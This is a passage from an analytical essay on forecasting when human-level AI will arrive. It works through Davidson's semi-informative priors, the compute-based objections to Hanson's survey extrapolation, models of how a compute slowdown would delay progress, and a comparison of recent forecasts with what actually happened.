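The number b is also the median wait at the start, because the formula gives one half when n is zero and k equals b. A first-trial probability of 1/300 therefore means that in 1956 you would have given even odds of AGI within 299 years.

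Davidson's central estimate is 1/300, within a preferred range from 1/1,000 to 1/100. It draws on four groups of past cases:

| Cases | Evidence | First-trial probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build | Eleven successes, with a median time of 75 years | Above 1/3,000, with 1/300 as a cautious estimate and 1/50 as an optimistic one |
| Transformative technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Ten in progress, with less than half a success expected in ten years | Below 1/100 |
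| Developments that transformed work and society | Perhaps two in history | Below 1/130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | An unsolved one has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved each year | About 1/170 |

Davidson calls all four arguments fairly weak. For example, the eleven cases were all successes, which is why the cautious estimate is so much lower than 75 years would suggest. The method therefore relies on judgement about how long hard projects usually take, but it doesn't require any opinion about how far AI has come.

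### How little the failures change

With a first-trial probability of 1/300, b is 299. After 64 failures, the chance of AGI by 2036 is

16/(299 + 64 + 16) = 16/379, or 4.2 percent

If AGI as Davidson defines it hasn't arrived by the end of 2026, there will have been 70 failures and ten years will be left. The chance by 2036 is then

10/(299 + 70 + 10) = 10/379, or 2.6 percent

Nearly all of this drop comes from having ten years left instead of sixteen. If you look sixteen years ahead both times, the six extra years of failure lower the chance only from 4.22 to 4.16 percent. Each further failed year lowers the yearly chance so little that it wouldn't fall to half its original 1/300 until 2256.

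This table repeats the calculation for other first-trial probabilities. Its second column shows what a forecaster in 1956 would have predicted for the next sixteen years.

| First-trial probability | First 16 years, seen from 1956 | By 2036, seen from 2020 | By 2036, seen from the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 94% | 20% | 12% |
| 1/50 | 25% | 12% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 14% | 8.9% | 5.6% |
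| 1/300 | 5.1% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.6% | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| 1/3,000 | 0.53% | 0.52% | 0.3% |

Davidson argues that decades of failure to build AGI are not enough to make it very unlikely soon, and the table shows why. Failure is strong evidence against extreme optimism, and cuts Laplace's chance for a sixteen-year period from 94 percent to 20. But it barely changes the estimate of anyone who already expected a long wait. To get a figure as low as 1.5 percent by 2036, you have to start at about 1/1,000, which means thinking in 1956 that AGI would probably take a thousand years. That may have been a reasonable view, but it would need a justification other than the failures since then.

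The estimate also depends on when you start counting failures. People have arguably wanted to automate their work since civilisation began, and counting from 5000 BC gives far more than 64 failures and a chance of only about 0.2 percent by 2036. However, this treats a year of Bronze Age farming as an attempt at AGI equal to a year of modern research. Davidson tries weighting each year by world population, economic growth or technological progress. The seven thousand years before 1956 then count for between 139 and 220 modern years, and the chance by 2036 is between 1 and 7 percent.

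Davidson also considers counting failures only from 2000, roughly when a billion dollars could first buy computing power comparable to a human brain's. This raises the chance of human-level AI by 2036 from 4.2 to 4.8 percent if the first-trial probability is 1/300, and from 8.9 to 12 percent if it is 1/100. The increase is larger at 1/100 because the earlier years of failure lower a higher starting probability more.

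The results are surprisingly close to Hanson's. With 1/300, the median further wait in 2020 was 363 years (299 plus 64), and the answers Hanson collected implied 372. This is a coincidence, since Davidson's figure uses none of Hanson's evidence. But Davidson's version still gives a 4 percent chance within sixteen years, because it doesn't assume that most of the distance lies ahead.

### Counting research and computing power

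Counting each calendar year as one trial gives 1960 and 2020 equal weight, even though far more people were working on AI in 2020. Davidson therefore also tries defining a trial as a 1 percent increase in the total years of work that AI researchers have ever done.

To choose a first-trial probability for this, Davidson assumes that the calendar-year forecast is right for a field whose research grows at 4.3 percent a year, the average for American research from 1930 to 2014. AI research seems to have grown at about 11 percent a year, judging by the number of papers. Each year of AI research therefore contained about two and a half years' worth of typical growth. The 64 failed years count as about 159, and the sixteen years to 2036 as about 40:

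40/(299 + 159 + 40) = 8 percent

This is about twice the calendar-year figure. Faster growth increases both past failures and future attempts, but at a first-trial probability of 1/300 the extra failures don't lower the estimate much.

Davidson's other definition of a trial is a 1 percent increase in the most computing power used to develop a single AI system. This version gives a central estimate of 15 percent by 2036 and is the most speculative. Parts of it rely on guesses about how much computation a human brain does by age thirty, or how much evolution needed to produce one. Spending on the largest system in 2036 could be anything from $100 million to $100 billion.

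Davidson then combines the definitions, giving each a starting weight of 30 percent and keeping the remaining 10 percent for the possibility that AGI can't be built. These weights also must change as failures accumulate, just as the forecaster with two possible hazards came to favour the lower one.

The same reasoning counts heavily against Laplace's rule. In 1956, Laplace's rule gave only a 1.5 percent chance of 64 failures in a row, while a first-trial probability of 1/300 gave 82 percent. Someone who had trusted both equally in 1956 should have given Laplace's rule a weight of less than 2 percent by 2020.

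The combined estimate is an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036 and 20 percent by 2100. Davidson's low settings give 1 percent by 2036 and 5 percent by 2100, while the high settings give 18 percent and 35 percent. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an illustrated guide to the report, puts the median after 2100. The estimate reaches 10 percent in about 2044.

If AGI might be impossible, a higher first-trial probability can lower the estimated chance of building it soon. Suppose that in 1956 you had put the chance that AGI is impossible at 20 percent, and treated each calendar year as a trial. A first-trial probability of 1/50 gives a 7.9 percent chance of AGI by 2036, but 1/10 gives only 5.9 percent. At 1/10, 64 failures would be very surprising if AGI were possible, so they raise the chance that it is impossible from 20 to 67 percent.

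### If AGI needs several achievements

The simple version wrongly makes AGI more likely in 1956 than in any later year. Nobody could have built AGI before the advances it depends on. Davidson tries to fix this by supposing that AGI requires several independent achievements, such as human-level vision, language and planning. Each has its own run of trials, and AGI arrives once all the achievements have been made.

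For a fair comparison, Davidson keeps the chance of AGI within the first hundred years at about 25 percent. With two achievements, each then needs a first-trial probability of about 1/100. The chance of having both after n years is (n/(99 + n))², which is 15.4 percent by 2020 and 20.0 percent by 2036. If AGI hadn't arrived by 2020, the chance by 2036 was therefore

(20.0 − 15.4)/(100 − 15.4) = 5.4 percent

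With a hundred achievements it is 6.9 percent. Both figures are higher than the original 4.2 percent because requiring more achievements makes AGI very unlikely in the early decades, so more of the 25 percent has to fall in the later ones.

Davidson also simulated a version in which the achievements have to come in order. With ten steps, the yearly chance stays low for longer than in the simple version, then overtakes it after about fifty years of effort. After that, the two chances stay within a factor of about two.

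Unlike in the four-step model, the forecaster here doesn't know how many steps remain.

Suppose instead that you use Laplace's rule for each achievement and know which ones nobody has managed after 64 years:

| Achievements still missing in 2020 | Chance of AGI by 2036 | Chance by 2120 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 61% |
| 2 | 4% | 37% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 22% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 8% |

Three missing achievements are enough to bring the chance by 2036 below 1 percent, even with Laplace's very optimistic rule. This is the strongest argument for a low estimate, and Hanson's respondents could in principle supply the missing information. But the calculation assumes that the achievements are completely independent, so even if researchers had already managed 997 of 1,000, their success would not raise the estimated chance of managing the last three.

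### What reviewers objected to

Davidson had several academics, including Hanson, review the report before publication. In his *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020), Hanson says that a good mathematical paper states its assumptions and conclusions clearly in the abstract and introduction, so that a reader who trusts the authors can skip the rest. Readers of a worse paper have to dig for assumptions "scattered throughout the paper".

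The published report lists its main inputs in a table near the beginning, but some important choices are easy to miss. For example, the 15 percent estimate from computing power puts half its weight on a late start time, which the summary mentions only in a note.

The philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser also reviewed the report, and Davidson replied to them on whether AI research is a series of trials with a constant chance of success. Davidson agrees that it isn't, and says the trials are only a way to produce a reasonable spread of probability over arrival times. Davidson expects that any other reasonable spread, based on the same views about difficulty and past failure, would give a chance of human-level AI by 2036 within a factor of two of the report's.

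The versions with several achievements support this up to a point, though Davidson admits that the argument isn't conclusive. A commenter on *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*, a copy of Epoch AI's guide on the forum LessWrong, similarly argues that the first-trial probability and the past cases behind it mostly determine the result. This is fair, but the difficulty then lies in choosing the first-trial probability, which Davidson considers both the most important input and the hardest to estimate.

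Another reviewer objected to expressing the uncertainty as a single probability measure. You would give a coin you know is fair a 50 percent chance of landing heads, and you might say the same of a coin you know nothing about, but you would be much more confident in the first figure. The reviewer wanted to keep several probability distributions, each with its own weight, and to choose actions that limit your possible regret.

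Davidson's reply gives an example where this could change a decision. Suppose that investing in AI safety research is worth 3 if AGI is near and nothing if it is far away, while not investing is worth 1 either way. AGI is near in only one of your five equally plausible forecasts. Investing is then worth 0.6 on average, which is less than 1, so going by the average you wouldn't invest. But if you invest and AGI is far away, you end up 1 worse off than if you had made the better choice, and if you don't invest and AGI is near, you end up 2 worse off. Someone who wants to keep the larger of these regrets as small as possible will therefore invest.

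Davidson wanted to begin with the simplest version of the analysis, and pointed out that comparing decision rules would mean listing the possible actions and what each was worth. Leaving that comparison to separate work seems reasonable. The objection is mostly about how to use a forecast and doesn't show that 8 percent is too high or too low, but it is a good reason to quote the range of 1 to 18 percent alongside that figure.

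The same reviewer worried about events the model doesn't account for, such as a government turning against AI research or a country attacking a rival that seemed close to AGI. Either would change the chance of success. Davidson accepted that the report probably leaves out considerations nobody had thought of, and that it offers only one perspective.

### What the method leaves out

Davidson asks what someone should believe if they went into isolation in 1956 and received only yearly updates on the number of researchers, the computing power they used and whether AGI had arrived. This person knows nothing about what AI can do or what AI researchers expect.

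Davidson's summary for Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, describes the result as a starting point that forecasters can adjust up or down using more specific evidence. In the full report, Davidson acknowledges that some people consider the excluded evidence the most important. Extrapolating makes more sense if you can measure how far you have come and how fast you are going, as with the number of transistors on a chip. Hanson's method assumes that experienced researchers can estimate both for AI by judgement. If you don't trust those judgements, you can still use Davidson's method to estimate the yearly chance.

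In 2021, the evidence this method leaves out mostly pointed to a lower chance in the near term. AI systems were clearly well short of AGI, and Davidson thought people might be able to rule AGI out for the next five years. Assuming no AGI by 2025 lowers the combined estimate for 2036 from 8.0 to 4.6 percent.

By late 2026, that assumption had turned out to be true under a strict definition, so 4.6 percent is a better summary of Davidson's central estimate than the more familiar 8 percent. The 2026 expert panel's answers imply about a 20 percent chance by 2039. The panel used a different definition and a deadline three years later, but its experts had also seen what the latest models could do, whereas the calendar-year version of Davidson's method treats 2026 as one more year of failure, with the same weight as 1974.

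## Counting years or counting resources

Hanson's extrapolation also gives every year the same weight, but AI researchers had about a thousand times more computing power in 2012 than in 1992. If that growth helped a subfield cover 5 percent of the distance to human-level AI, a straight-line extrapolation assumes another thousandfold increase for each further 5 percent, or nineteen such increases for the remaining 95 percent.

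Mark Xu, an AI safety researcher, made this objection in an essay based on interviews with Carl Shulman, who has long worked on AI forecasting. It is the strongest objection to the method so far. Xu sent Hanson a draft but got no response.

### A training run of 10^76 operations

Xu and Shulman split the growth in computing power into two trends. The price of a calculation had been falling tenfold every 7.7 years, and the world economy had been growing by 3.5 percent a year. They assumed that spending on the largest training run would grow only as fast as the economy, which ignores the recent surge in AI spending. Over the 372 years that AI Impacts got from Hanson's sample, computing would become 10^48 times cheaper and budgets 10^5 times bigger, so the largest run would use 10^53 times more computing power. OpenAI's GPT-3, then at the frontier, had taken about 10^23 operations to train,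 so the largest run at the end of that period would take about 10^76 operations.

Here is the same calculation for two of the shorter waits:

| Whose answers | Wait from 2020 | Growth in computing power | Largest training run by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's sample | 372 years | 10^53 times | 10^76 operations |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years in the field | 142 years | 10^20 times | 10^43 operations |
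| 2016 survey, everyone | 36 years | 10^5 times | 10^28 operations |

Evolution produced human intelligence with far fewer than 10^76 operations. Xu and Shulman describe 10^43 as an evolutionary amount of computing, and 10^76 is 10^33 times more. The Earth's energy supply could also never have powered 10^76 operations. Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, known as Landauer's limit. All the sunlight that has reached the Earth in 4.5 billion years would be enough for about 10^55 erasures at room temperature, and an ordinary arithmetic operation involves many erasures.

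Xu and Shulman know that prices can't keep falling for 372 years. The comparison with evolution counters a defence of the straight line that accepts this and concludes that growth will stop, progress will stall and human-level AI will take even longer than Hanson thinks. If a blind process produced intelligence with about 10^43 operations, people shouldn't need vastly more, so each further thousandfold increase must eventually bring much more than 5 percent. Xu and Shulman conclude that researchers will perceive most of the progress near the end.

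The comparison would be misleading if evolution had been extremely lucky. People can only find themselves on a planet where intelligence evolved, however unlikely that was, so our existence doesn't show that intelligence was easy to evolve. Xu and Shulman don't think luck hides much of the difficulty, based on the timing of the main steps in evolution, similar abilities that evolved more than once, and what existing computers can already do.

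The objection is weaker against the 142-year wait. Xu and Shulman call 10^43 operations "more arguable but still extremely high", since human designers should be able to beat evolution. The objection also applies to the 36-year wait, although that wait looks unproblematic in the table. The people who answered in 2016 were mostly looking back over about six years, when the computing power behind the largest models grew roughly tenfold a year, and nobody could sustain that growth for another 36 years.

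### Ten percent of the way to $10 billion

Xu and Shulman illustrate their conclusion with an investment. At 10 percent growth a year, $1 takes about 241 years to become $10 billion. It reaches $1 billion after about 217 years, when an investor might say it was 10 percent of the way there. Multiplying the elapsed time by ten would then give an estimate of 2,174 years in total, although only 24 more are needed.

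You could also measure progress in the same account by counting tenfold increases instead of dollars. Turning $1 into $10 billion takes ten of them, so you are 10 percent of the way there when you have $10. This happens after 24 years, and multiplying by ten gives the right answer, 240 years.

Hanson's question gives poor estimates here if the investor measures progress in dollars. In year 217, the account has covered about 9 percent of the remaining distance in the last twenty years. That looks like a typical answer from Hanson's list, but it implies a wait of 211 years when the true wait is 24. Fifty years earlier, the answer would have been 0.07 percent, implying a wait of about 27,500 years when the true wait was 74.

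The formula for accelerating progress gave similar results, but its rate of acceleration was arbitrary. Xu and Shulman offer a reason to expect acceleration, but they don't show that researchers think about progress in something like dollars. They can't, because nobody knows what unit Hanson's respondents had in mind.

Their best evidence is the chimpanzee, whose brain is within a factor of ten of ours in size. People would probably rate an AI with a chimpanzee's abilities as much less than 90 percent of the way to human level. Yet chimpanzees appeared only after more than 99 percent of evolutionary time and more than 90 percent of the growth in brain size. The second figure must measure growth in doublings rather than absolute size, because a chimpanzee's brain is only about a third as big as a person's. Someone judging evolution's progress by ability would have thought human intelligence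 was far off until just before it arrived.

The comparison with chimpanzees fits language and analogical reasoning much better than vision or grasping. Chimpanzees see and grasp things about as well as we do, so a robot hand with a chimpanzee's skill would be nearly at human level. Aaron Dollar estimated that his field had covered less than 1 percent of the distance to that level in twenty years.

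The survey answers are mixed on whether progress has accelerated. Xu and Shulman cite the majority in the 2016 survey who reported acceleration. But Hanson's first respondents noticed none between 1992 and 2012, although computing power grew a thousandfold. An account growing by 10 percent a year gains 2.6 times as much in its second decade as in its first, and a researcher would probably notice a difference that big in the progress of their field. If progress was accelerating in those years, it was probably accelerating more slowly than the growth of such an account.

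### Computing power or ideas

The objection fails if computing power was never the bottleneck. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who otherwise found the argument convincing, pointed out that even with unlimited computing power we might not know how to build human-level AI.

Hanson can't easily use this defence. *The Age of Em* is his 2016 book about "ems", computer emulations of individual human brains, which he expects to arrive before ordinary human-level AI. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes Hanson as writing that "algorithm progress seems driven by hardware progress". On this view, people always have plenty of decent ideas for algorithms but need faster computers to try them out, so algorithms will keep improving only if hardware does.

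Hanson's evidence for this is thin. It comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), in which Grace found that better algorithms had contributed 50 to 100 percent as much as better hardware. Peter McCluskey objects in *AGI Timelines* (2016) that algorithms and hardware could improve at similar rates because of some third factor, and that Grace's report doesn't address whether hardware made the better algorithms possible. He gives Hanson's claim less than a 50 percent chance of being right.

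Later work has made the claim more plausible. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a handful of changes that help more as training runs get bigger. Such changes help little without a lot of computing power, so the gain can't be clearly credited to either ideas or computing power. Epoch AI also thinks much of the gain may come from better data, and warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates nearly tenfold.

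Even if ideas are the limit, the number of people looking for them has also been growing, by about 11 percent a year if Davidson's count of papers is a fair guide. At that rate, the field would need nearly 10^17 times as many researchers after 372 years. The straight-line extrapolation therefore requires impossible growth in people as well as computers, unless progress depends mostly on time passing rather than on resources.

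Hanson thinks extra researchers help less than you might expect. In the cases he knows of where somebody measured it, the rate of progress grew roughly as the square root of the number of researchers, so four times as many people doubled the rate. A subfield growing 11 percent a year should therefore progress 2.8 times as fast after twenty years, but the researchers Hanson asked in 2012 noticed nothing like that. The simplest explanation is that the problems got harder about as fast as people and computers were added. If so, progress would stay steady only as long as those resources kept growing.

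### Hanson's doublings

Hanson counts economic doublings more than years. He argues that economic growth comes mainly from innovation, and that AI advances as part of innovation in general. The world economy doubles about every fifteen years, so three centuries at past rates means about twenty doublings. If ems arrive halfway through and make the economy double every month, he expects the last ten doublings to take ten months.

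So Hanson might readily accept an enormous resource requirement. The "centuries" are the time twenty doublings would take at today's growth rate. This answers part of Xu and Shulman's objection, because it explains why Hanson would expect AI's needs to grow along with everything else, but it doesn't answer the comparison with evolution.

While the economy grows steadily, counting its doublings gives the same dates as counting years. Counting computing power gives different ones. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) cites an estimate by Epoch AI that the computing power behind AI training runs doubles every six months. That is a thousandfold increase in five years, where it used to take twenty. Take a researcher who said 5 percent in 2012, and suppose progress is proportional to the number of multiplications:

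| What counts | What brought the first 5 percent | Further progress expected by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Years | 20 years | 3.5% |
| Doublings of the world economy | 1⅓ doublings | 3.5% |
| Computing power for the largest models | A thousandfold increase | 14% |

The figure in the last row is four times the others, even without loading towards the end. Hanson's version assumes that AI keeps its usual pace relative to the rest of the economy. That was reasonable for 1992 to 2012, but AI companies have since increased their spending much faster than the economy has grown.

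### When resources grow more slowly

A graph of AI progress against time doesn't show how fast the inputs are growing. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* lists staff, data and investment alongside computing power, and points out that exponential growth gets exponentially harder to sustain. A forecaster who attributes the recent speed-up to growing resources should therefore expect the yearly chance of human-level AI to fall when that growth slows.

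Suppose each tenfold increase in computing power has a 15 percent chance of being the one that produces human-level AI. Davidson's trials based on computing power work in a similar way. The 15 percent is only for illustration, but the differences between the rows don't depend much on it:

| Yearly growth in computing power | Chance per year |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 7.5% |
| 50 percent | 2.8% |
| 41 percent (a thousandfold in twenty years) | 2.4% |
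| 3.5 percent (as fast as the world economy) | 0.24% |

The first two rates come from Benjamin Todd's *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, which the careers charity 80,000 Hours published in 2025 and updated in autumn 2026. Todd says the computing power available for training and running AI is tripling every year and can probably keep doing so until at least 2028.

After that, chip factories could become the limit. AI chips already take up about half of the most advanced production capacity, so their makers can't grow much longer by taking capacity from phones. New factories need lithography machines from a single Dutch company, ASML, which might only support 20 percent annual growth in chip production from 2029. If chips also get 30 percent more efficient each year, computing power grows by about 50 percent a year. Todd expects that two years' worth of progress would then take three to five years.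 The 50 percent growth rate is close to the one behind Hanson's first answers, though it starts from a far higher level of computing power.

Todd concludes that the yearly chance will fall substantially if AI can't contribute to AI research by 2028 to 2032, but Todd's percentages imply a smaller drop. In 2025, Todd saw a roughly even chance of transformative AI arriving by around 2030. The updated version gives 40 percent to a fast scenario, 30 percent to arrival after that but before 2036, and 30 percent to everything else. If "fast" means by the end of 2029, the chance is about 15 percent a year until then and 11 percent a year for the next six years. Todd says the percentages can move by 25 points depending on the day, so the difference between these rates means little.

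*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models the slowdown more formally. It uses METR's time horizon, the length of software task that an AI can complete in 50% of attempts, measured by how long the task takes a person. This horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

In their model, the horizon depends on the computing power used for training, multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Researchers improve the algorithms by running experiments, which also need computing power, and each improvement can make the next one harder to find. If training and experiments both grow at a rate g, the horizon grows at

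γ(1 + λ/β)g

γ is how strongly the horizon responds to better training, λ is how much experiments help, and β is how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If all three stay constant, halving g halves the growth of the horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues then use OpenAI's own spending projections, under which growth slows from about 2028. AI would then reach month-long tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 under the old trend. If the AI has to succeed 80 percent of the time, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress they require falls in the slow period.

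Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, in which the algorithms stay the same and only the size of the training run changes. A single value of γ fitted both families fairly well, although progress levelled off a little for the largest models, and they don't consider the evidence decisive. The steady trend they started from may also have ended, since 80,000 Hours reports that the horizon has been doubling every four months since 2024. Whitfill and colleagues' model can account for this only if growth in computing power also sped up or one of the constants changed.

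### Which line to extend

Figures like these give very different dates depending on how you assume growth will continue. In an essay that Epoch AI published in 2025, Ege Erdil estimated that the world pays about $20 trillion a year for work that people could do remotely, then asked when the revenue of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, would reach that level. If revenue kept growing at its average percentage rate, it would take seven or eight years. But since early 2023, Nvidia's annualised revenue had risen by a roughly constant $20 billion each quarter, and at that pace it would take about 250 years.

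Erdil rejected both and chose a curve in between, with the growth rate falling by about 30 percent each time revenue doubles. Erdil based this on the internet industry, whose revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but, after inflation, doubled at most twice in the next 25 years. Erdil's median estimate for automating all remote work was about twenty years, with a 30 percent chance of it happening within ten.

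Nvidia's revenue is a strange thing to extrapolate, because it measures what people spend on AI, not what AI does for them. 80,000 Hours uses the revenue of the leading AI developers, which at least comes from customers who want the results. That revenue was running at about $100 billion a year in autumn 2026, and Todd guesses that $10 trillion a year would mean AI was close to doing most remote work. If revenue tripled every year, it would reach that level in about four years. But it had grown faster than that, by 4.7 times in 2025 and at a rate of 5.5 times in 2026, and at either rate it would take less than three years. If it rose by only about $80 billion each year, it would take more than a century.

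These figures don't yet show the slowdown that Erdil expected. That is only weak evidence that it won't come, since internet companies could also have reported no slowdown in 1999, just before the dot-com crash.

### When AI does the research

The slowdown could also matter less if AI takes over some of the work of improving AI. Companies can't keep multiplying their human researchers either. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to 3,000 in March 2025, and Todd expects the research workforce to grow more slowly in the early 2030s unless AI can replace some researchers.

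According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic's staff reported in a survey that AI made their coding 1.25 times as fast, and in another survey seven months later that it made it 4 times as fast. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group that models AI timelines, think the true figure at AI companies is about 2, but that it would reach 20 in 2028 if the trend continued. They think that would be enough to start speeding up AI progress.

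Faster coding speeds up research by a smaller factor than it speeds up coding. If a researcher spends half the week coding, a fourfold speed-up in coding makes the whole job only 1.6 times as fast, and a twentyfold one makes it 1.9 times as fast. Any speed-up beyond a doubling has to come from AI doing the other half as well, which includes deciding what to try and making sense of the results.

Even an unlimited supply of AI researchers might have to wait for computers to run their experiments. Whitfill and colleagues assume that computing power is the only limit on better algorithms, so their model rules out a runaway acceleration. Erdil also expects the need for experiments and data to hold AI researchers back, but still gave about a 10 percent chance that, within the next decade, algorithms would improve ten times faster for at least a few months without much growth in the world's stock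 of chips. If that happened, the yearly chance of human-level AI could rise while growth in computing power slowed.

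## Choosing which past cases to compare with

Erdil, Todd, and Whitfill and colleagues all extrapolate from a few years of data on AI companies and their models. Hanson uses a much longer record, in which people were repeatedly impressed by AI and then disappointed, and expects human-level AI in about 2150. Either approach can be called an outside view, so that label is not a reason to believe one date over another.

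### Earlier booms

In the 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Hanson listed earlier booms of interest in AI in the 1930s, the 1960s and 70s, and the 1990s. Each time, people mainly pointed to demos of things machines hadn't been able to do before. Hanson accepted that AlphaGo was an unusually large step, but thought computing had produced steps like it throughout the previous seventy years. So he wanted to know what evidence there was that "now is different".

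In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, Hanson put the median date for human-level AI at roughly 2150, with wide uncertainty, and was "pretty sure" that it wouldn't come within thirty years. The piece is undated, but Hanson probably wrote it in about 2022, because it presents GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E as the demos in the news and doesn't mention ChatGPT. The thirty years would then end in about 2052.

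Hanson's median of 2150 is more than two centuries earlier than the date AI Impacts extrapolated from his survey, so he evidently doesn't use the survey alone. That median also isn't enough to justify being pretty sure that human-level AI won't arrive in the first thirty years. With a constant yearly chance, the probability of arrival by 2052 would be 15 percent. If human-level AI needed two successive steps of equal expected length, the probability would be 6 percent. Hanson's confidence therefore depends on human-level AI still being more than one step away.

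Three failed booms are weak evidence by themselves. Laplace's rule would give the current boom a 1 in 5 chance of producing human-level AI, or 1 in 9 if you count one failure for each decade from the 1950s to the 2010s. The rule is too optimistic, but someone who started with a much lower estimate would hardly change it after three failures.

Hanson is more convincing when he distrusts impressions. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recalls that in October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and thought they would need another decade. Two months later, after trying some new ones, Karpathy wrote that programming was being "dramatically refactored". The agents had improved in between, so it was reasonable for him to reconsider, but two months is a short time for such a large revision to a ten-year estimate.

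Hanson's explanation is that "we are quite bad at judging distances in this terrain", because our minds feel simpler from the inside than they are. This is a problem for his own survey, which asks people to judge such a distance. He could reply that twenty years of experience makes them better at it. But people who judge distances badly can also overestimate them, and Wiblin points out that people kept predicting that AI was about to hit a wall.

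### What AI gets paid

Hanson's other comparison uses income, which is less misleading than audiences' reactions to demos. He observes that human workers earn by far the most in the world economy, followed by ordinary machines and then computers, with AI a distant last. AI's share of income had long been very low and was rising very slowly. He thinks it will be time to worry about AI displacing people once that share gets high.

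Keller Scholl and Hanson looked for signs of such a change in *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis* (2020), using 1,505 expert reports on how automated 832 types of American job were between 1999 and 2019. They tested possible predictors of a job's level of automation, including pay, employment, two published measures of how vulnerable a job is to automation, and 251 job features from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations.

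Pay, employment and the vulnerability measures together explained about 15 percent of the variation in how automated jobs were, while the best 25 job features explained about 55 percent. These features made sense for traditional kinds of automation, and the same ones predicted automation throughout the twenty years. Jobs had become more automated mainly because they had changed in ways that suited machines. Scholl and Hanson found no sign of a revolution in automation, and increases in automation did not predict changes in pay or employment.

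The study is useful because it describes what a revolution would look like in the data, with different kinds of jobs starting to become automated. But it ends in 2019, before companies sold language models on any scale, so it can't show whether a revolution has started since.

According to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning at a rate of $100 billion a year by July 2026. That is only half a percent of the $20 trillion that Erdil estimated the world pays for work people could do remotely, so Hanson is right that AI's share is low, but it is no longer rising slowly. Anthropic's revenue had reached a rate of $47 billion a year in May, and Wiblin says it had been growing for five and a half months at a pace that would multiply it by 85 in a year. That implies a rate of about $6 billion a year in December.

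Wiblin also reports that Anthropic probably charges more than twice what it costs to answer a prompt, so customers aren't just buying a subsidised product. The rent for an Nvidia H100, an AI chip from 2022, had risen by half since December, even though computing power normally gets about 30 percent cheaper each year.

Dwarkesh Patel used a measure similar to Hanson's in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025). He argued that if models were as capable as knowledge workers, companies would be spending trillions of dollars a year on them, and that AI revenue was four orders of magnitude short. That figure was probably an exaggeration even then. Seven months later, AI revenue of $100 billion was short of $20 trillion by a factor of 200.

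AI's share of pay could also stay low for a while after human-level AI exists. An AI that does a $1,000 job for $10 adds only $10 to AI's earnings, and firms take time to reorganise. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas say an explosion in AI's capabilities is already happening, but they think economic growth above 10 percent a year is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They consider 4 to 5 percent more reasonable. If they are right, economic data would be a poor guide to when machines first become able to do the work, which is the event the ESPAI definitions describe.

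### What Hanson has said since

In *AI risk, again*, Hanson (2023) predicted an economic transition within a few centuries from a different set of past cases: the beginnings of humanity, farming and industry, each of which greatly sped up growth. Three transitions in all of human history are too few to estimate the date of a fourth very precisely.

Hanson later found a reason to expect an even longer wait. In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, an undated post on his blog Overcoming Bias that seems to be from 2023 or 2024, he assumes that the rate of innovation is proportional to the size of the world economy. Because fertility is falling, he expects population to peak in about thirty years. The economy would then shrink, and innovation would nearly stop, perhaps for centuries.

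To estimate how much innovation remains, Hanson compares an economy that shrinks forever with one that keeps growing. If the first halves every H years and the second doubles every D years, the growing economy produces as much in T years as the shrinking one ever will when

2^(T/D) − 1 = H/D

which gives

T = D × log₂(1 + H/D)

The world economy has doubled about every 24 years since 1980. If it halved every 60 years after its peak, the innovation from then on would equal about 43 years' worth at the familiar pace. Adding the thirty years before the peak gives 73 years' worth, or as much as we would otherwise have seen by about 2097. Hanson thinks it will be "quite a challenge" to reach human-level AI with that much innovation.

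This is hard to reconcile with a median of 2150. If the yearly chance is constant, that median implies only about a third of the probability falls before 2097, and the pause would push most of the rest centuries into the future. The argument also depends on machines replacing the missing people only when they reach human level, but AI that did half the work of research would already make up for some of them.

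By 2026 Hanson seemed, if anything, to expect a longer wait for brain emulations, the kind of AI that begins the future in *The Age of Em*. In Info-Tech Research Group's interview *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)*, he said he had come to fear, "and maybe even expect", that this future would come later than he had hoped. We can infer little from this about language models.

In a 2026 Overcoming Bias post, *this time is always different*, Hanson describes AI systems as our descendants and argues against pausing their development. One reader thought he must have changed his mind, because he used to think human-level AI was decades or centuries away. Another asked whether it still seemed likely in the next century. A reply, apparently from Hanson, read "I said nothing about timescales here." He doesn't seem to have published a new median, and 2150 remains the best-known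 figure.

### How recent forecasts turned out

Recent predictions about AI, unlike those from the past seventy years of booms, have mostly underestimated progress. In October 2026 Todd checked forecasts covering the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, as what they expected in six months typically took six to eighteen months.

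| What they forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
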